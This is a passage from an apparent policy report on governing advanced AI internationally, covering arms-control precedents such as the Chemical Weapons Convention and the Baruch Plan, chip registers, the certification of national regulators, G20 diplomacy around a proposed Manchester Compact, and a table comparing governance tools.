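The article lists the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, with its "intrusive verification regime", but does not discuss it. The convention is probably the best candidate for a counterexample. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to it. Its inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. Any member can request a *challenge inspection* of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, according to Wasil and colleagues. Under the inspectors' supervision, Russia finished destroying about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of about 28,000 tonnes in 2023.

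But chemical weapons had substitutes. By 1993 both countries had precise conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, while gas depends on the weather and works badly against troops with masks. The convention is therefore consistent with the paper's main finding, though it contradicts the paper's broader statement that the list "does not include a single precedent" for verified limits that would constrain the major powers.

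Nuclear treaties contradict the broader statement too. The paper's list describes verification under the 1991 START treaty as "National Technical Means", which mostly means satellites, but each side could also inspect the other at short notice and keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock, as Wasil and colleagues describe. However, START mainly limited how many missiles and warheads each side deployed, and left both with enough to destroy the other.

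The main finding is weaker than it sounds, because once countries have given up a weapon, it is easy to say that it had a substitute. Whether governments accept limits on AI depends largely on what they believe about it. If they expect the strongest AI to decide wars, history suggests that they will refuse limits. If they come to think that nobody can control it, they will see it more like a biological weapon, which was easy to give up partly because the germs could infect the attacker's own troops.

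The convention also shows how difficult enforcement can be. No country has requested a challenge inspection. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives no such right. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but it cannot punish a member that a great power protects.

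### An international monopoly

An *international monopoly* would avoid the problem of checking on rival projects by leaving only one. A treaty body would control an input needed to build the strongest AI, most likely advanced chips. Countries and companies could still write software and use AI, but nobody could carry out the largest training runs without the body's involvement. Its inspectors would mainly need to make sure that nobody else had collected enough chips for such a run. Because they would not have to judge the purpose of every training run, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the monitoring to be less intrusive than under a cap.

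The United States proposed something like this for nuclear energy in 1946. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal, had unanimously concluded that inspections alone would not provide security. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

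*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China would probably see an AI monopoly built on American chips and companies the same way.

The main objection is that the body, or whichever country captured it, would be extremely powerful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that training runs could require digital keys held by several governments, so that any of them could block one. A cruder safeguard would be to build the data centres where any major power could easily bomb them. Neither safeguard would help much if someone stole a finished model.

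An international monopoly on training the largest models would require the most from domestic law. Each country would have to forbid its companies to train such models, which in the United States could require enormous compensation. The ban would also have to cover public laboratories, because a law like New York's, which applies only to nongovernmental developers, would let a federal laboratory compete with the international body.

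### Certifying national regulators

A less ambitious proposal would not cover armed forces. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. It would check whether a country's regulator upheld international standards, and the regulator would continue to supervise the companies.

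Under the plan, members would enforce the certificate through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. If a German carmaker designed its engines with a model from such a country, it could not export the cars to member countries. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries. A small country that used lax rules to attract AI companies could then offer them few customers and few advanced chips.

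Aviation works in a similar way. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines, however safe, could not add flights to the United States until the agency found in September 2023 that the regulator met them again. This gave the airlines a reason to want a stricter regulator. An import ban on AI would be harder to enforce because inspectors cannot tell from a finished engine what software helped design it, whereas a plane has to land at an airport.

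The United States would probably need a national standard to qualify, because it now has only three states' laws and a voluntary federal review.

The plan covers only civilian AI because governments are much more willing to let outsiders examine a civilian regulator than an army. International aviation law also excludes military aircraft. In most countries, the AI rules would give a certifier little on military AI to examine anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample. Governments often do not publish their rules on military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country with no published rules has any.

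Emery-Xu and colleagues, including Trager, think certification holds great promise for civilian risks but would not stop a military race. Certification could even help a certified country's army, because if a good civilian regulator keeps the country supplied with advanced chips, the defence ministry can buy them too.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield combines several of these strategies into four institutions, each of which builds on the one before:

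1. **Domestic regulation.** Companies report large training runs in advance, and later need approval for them. Auditors check the biggest data centres, and independent evaluators test models before release.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It sets common standards, monitors compliance, and helps countries share the benefits of AI. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it could eventually inspect individual sites, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would examine regulators.
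3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards.
4. **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and companies carry out frontier training runs together.

At every stage, the reward for taking part is access to chips. This is a strong incentive because better chips soon replace any that a country stockpiles. Belfield also cites an estimate that the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect ordinary computers and phones.

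Belfield expects the agency would probably start without China because of the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls, and fears of espionage. That would leave out the competitor American officials worry about most. Unlike the present controls, the Secure Chips Agreement offers China a way to regain access by proving that it meets the standards. The allied project would end competition among its members, but China might see it as another Manhattan Project.

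The plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips, as Belfield acknowledges, and on having enough time. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had no standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Belfield thinks the AI institutions could also take years or decades. The first of the four would be useful even if the others never followed, which is a good reason to begin with it.

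### What domestic law can supply

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how much an international agreement depends on domestic law. Every member must pass its own legislation and set up a national authority to deal with the inspectors. The convention took effect in 1997, but Congress did not pass the American law until October 1998, and the government needed more time to write regulations that made chemical companies declare what they produced. Inspections of American chemical plants could not begin until 2000. A country that already had such rules for AI could start inspections under an international AI agreement much sooner.

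Some domestic AI rules would produce records that treaty inspectors could use. California's SB 27 would require monthly reports on computing power, which inspectors could compare with the number of chips and the electricity use at each site. Illinois's annual audits would train people to examine AI companies.

The most useful record would be a register of advanced chips. Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would pick chips at random and ask the registered owners to produce them. If someone had diverted a fraction *f* of the chips and the auditors checked *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing would be

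1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose the register lists a million chips and smugglers have taken 20,000 of them, or 2%. Those chips could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. By checking just 200 chips on the register, auditors would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded request and timing the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. If someone had moved it from Frankfurt to Shanghai, the response would take nearly 60 milliseconds.

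Unlike a company's safety report, a chip register could reveal something about governments. If manufacturers reported every sale, other countries would know roughly how many chips an army had, even if it refused to say how it used them. Defence ministries would therefore want their own purchases exempted. If legislators agreed, the register would still help to catch smugglers, but rival countries could no longer rely on it as evidence of restraint.

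Export controls may give the leading country time to be careful by slowing a rival, though in the race models a desperate rival may take more risks. The United States can also offer to ease the controls in a negotiation with China. But that offer is useful only while China needs foreign chips, and the controls give China a strong reason to make its own.

If governments agree early on shared standards, such as computing thresholds and reporting deadlines, they will have fewer details to negotiate in a later international agreement, and companies can prepare one set of documents. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a few like-minded countries can harmonise their rules first and let others join. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began in the G7 and now has 40 members.

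### Whether domestic rules could delay a treaty

Domestic rules could also make a treaty less likely. A government that has just passed an AI law can tell worried voters that it has dealt with the problem. Legislators and officials also have limited time, and while they work on a national bill, the leading country may extend its lead and lose interest in limits. Hatz's review suggests that shocks such as the atomic bomb create brief periods in which governments consider radical proposals. Governments could use up such a period passing a modest law.

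The history of nuclear testing shows how this can happen. In the 1950s and early 1960s, radioactive fallout greatly alarmed the public. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped Soviet, American and British tests in the air, but allowed them underground. Public concern faded, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Countries did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force.

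Domestic rules can build industry support for international ones, as they did with the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used CFCs, chemicals that destroy ozone. American producers then had a reason to want limits on their foreign competitors, and by 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, supported an international agreement. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol the next year. AI companies that accept costly limits at home would have a similar reason to support a treaty.

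The two cases suggest that a domestic rule's effect on international efforts depends on whether powerful people still want further regulation once it passes. A disclosure law places little burden on companies, so it gives them no strong reason to push for a treaty, but it may reassure the public. A cap on computing power would put companies at a real disadvantage until other countries adopted one. They might respond by lobbying for a treaty or, probably more easily, for repeal of the cap. Legislators could reduce the risk of repeal by making the strictest limits depend on similar limits abroad.

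Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that purely national and regional approaches will fall short without international coordination. Britain has chosen to try for an international agreement before regulating domestically. But negotiations can take many years, and a government that promises to regulate after they succeed may never regulate at all.

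### Diplomacy in late 2026

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to obtain an agreement on AI in 2027. In September he presented the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on a core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has also said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

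The proposed agreement, the *Manchester Compact*, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). SB 53 and the Illinois law already include versions of the last two, so American companies could comply with much of the compact by doing what state law will soon require. But the value of independent checks depends on the quality of the tests they use. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

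The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a deal there would include the countries that matter most. But its leaders decide by consensus and cannot pass binding rules. They have sometimes used threats to get countries outside the group to act. In 2009 they threatened tax havens with sanctions, and the havens signed more than 300 agreements to share information by the end of the year. Most tax evaders did not react, but some moved their money to havens that had no agreement with their home country. An AI company facing strict rules in only some countries could similarly move to one without them.

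Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common safeguards with other countries before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament want stronger domestic oversight. If the G20 talks fail, Britain could reach 2028 without either the safeguards or the law. It would also have more influence in the talks if its own companies already had to follow the rules it was proposing to other countries.

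Trump has rejected global control of AI, but agreed with Xi Jinping in November to establish "minimum guardrails", a much smaller commitment than allowing foreign inspectors into data centres. China is more supportive of international institutions and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. But China will find it easier to support new institutions in general than to open its own military laboratories to one, and so will the United States if it changes its mind.

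Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Many want a treaty that bans weapons no commander can adequately control and regulates the rest. In November 2025 more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution encouraging this work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The Geneva group, whose mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, works by consensus, so either country can block a treaty there. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defines them so narrowly that a ban might cover few real weapons.

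Even with a treaty, compliance would be difficult to verify, because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software. Hatz describes research that recommends limits on specific, well-defined capabilities, or greater openness about military practice where countries cannot verify a limit. Domestic law could help with openness. Many countries already have to review whether a new weapon is lawful, and they could publish how they conduct those reviews without revealing how the weapon works.

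### The tools and their gaps

The table compares the domestic and international tools, including those that governments have only proposed. The last column gives the main risk that would remain even if a tool worked as intended.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Stage | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Researchers who care about colleagues' approval | Development and proliferation | Secret or very profitable work |
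| Voluntary company commitments | Companies that sign, for as long as they choose | Development and deployment | Companies can drop a promise when rivals do not share it |
| A supplier's terms of use | Customers who accept them, including governments | Deployment | Governments can change supplier |
| State laws on frontier developers | Companies that do business in the state | Development and deployment | Federal and foreign governments |
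| State and city limits on public agencies | Local police and other agencies | Deployment | Federal agencies |
| National disclosure, evaluation and approval rules | Companies in the national market | Development and deployment | Exempt defence work, and rivals abroad |
| Liability | Companies that can afford to pay | After harm occurs | Disasters too large for any company to pay for |
| Security duties for model weights | Companies directly, and foreign spies indirectly | Proliferation | The company's own government, and rivals' own models |
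| Export controls and NPT+ | Exporters, and countries outside the club | Proliferation | Races within the club |
| Certification of national regulators | Governments that want access to trade and chips | Development and deployment | Military AI |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members that endorse it, without legal force | Development and deployment | Governments that ignore it |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons (under discussion) | Armed forces of countries that join | Mainly deployment | Surveillance, cyberattacks, and countries that stay out |
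| Allied AI project (proposed) | Participating countries and companies | Development | Competition with countries outside it |
| Verified limits on development | Companies and governments of member countries | Development | Misuse of AI that stays below the limit |
| International monopoly | Every country and company | Development and proliferation | Abuse of power by whoever controls it |
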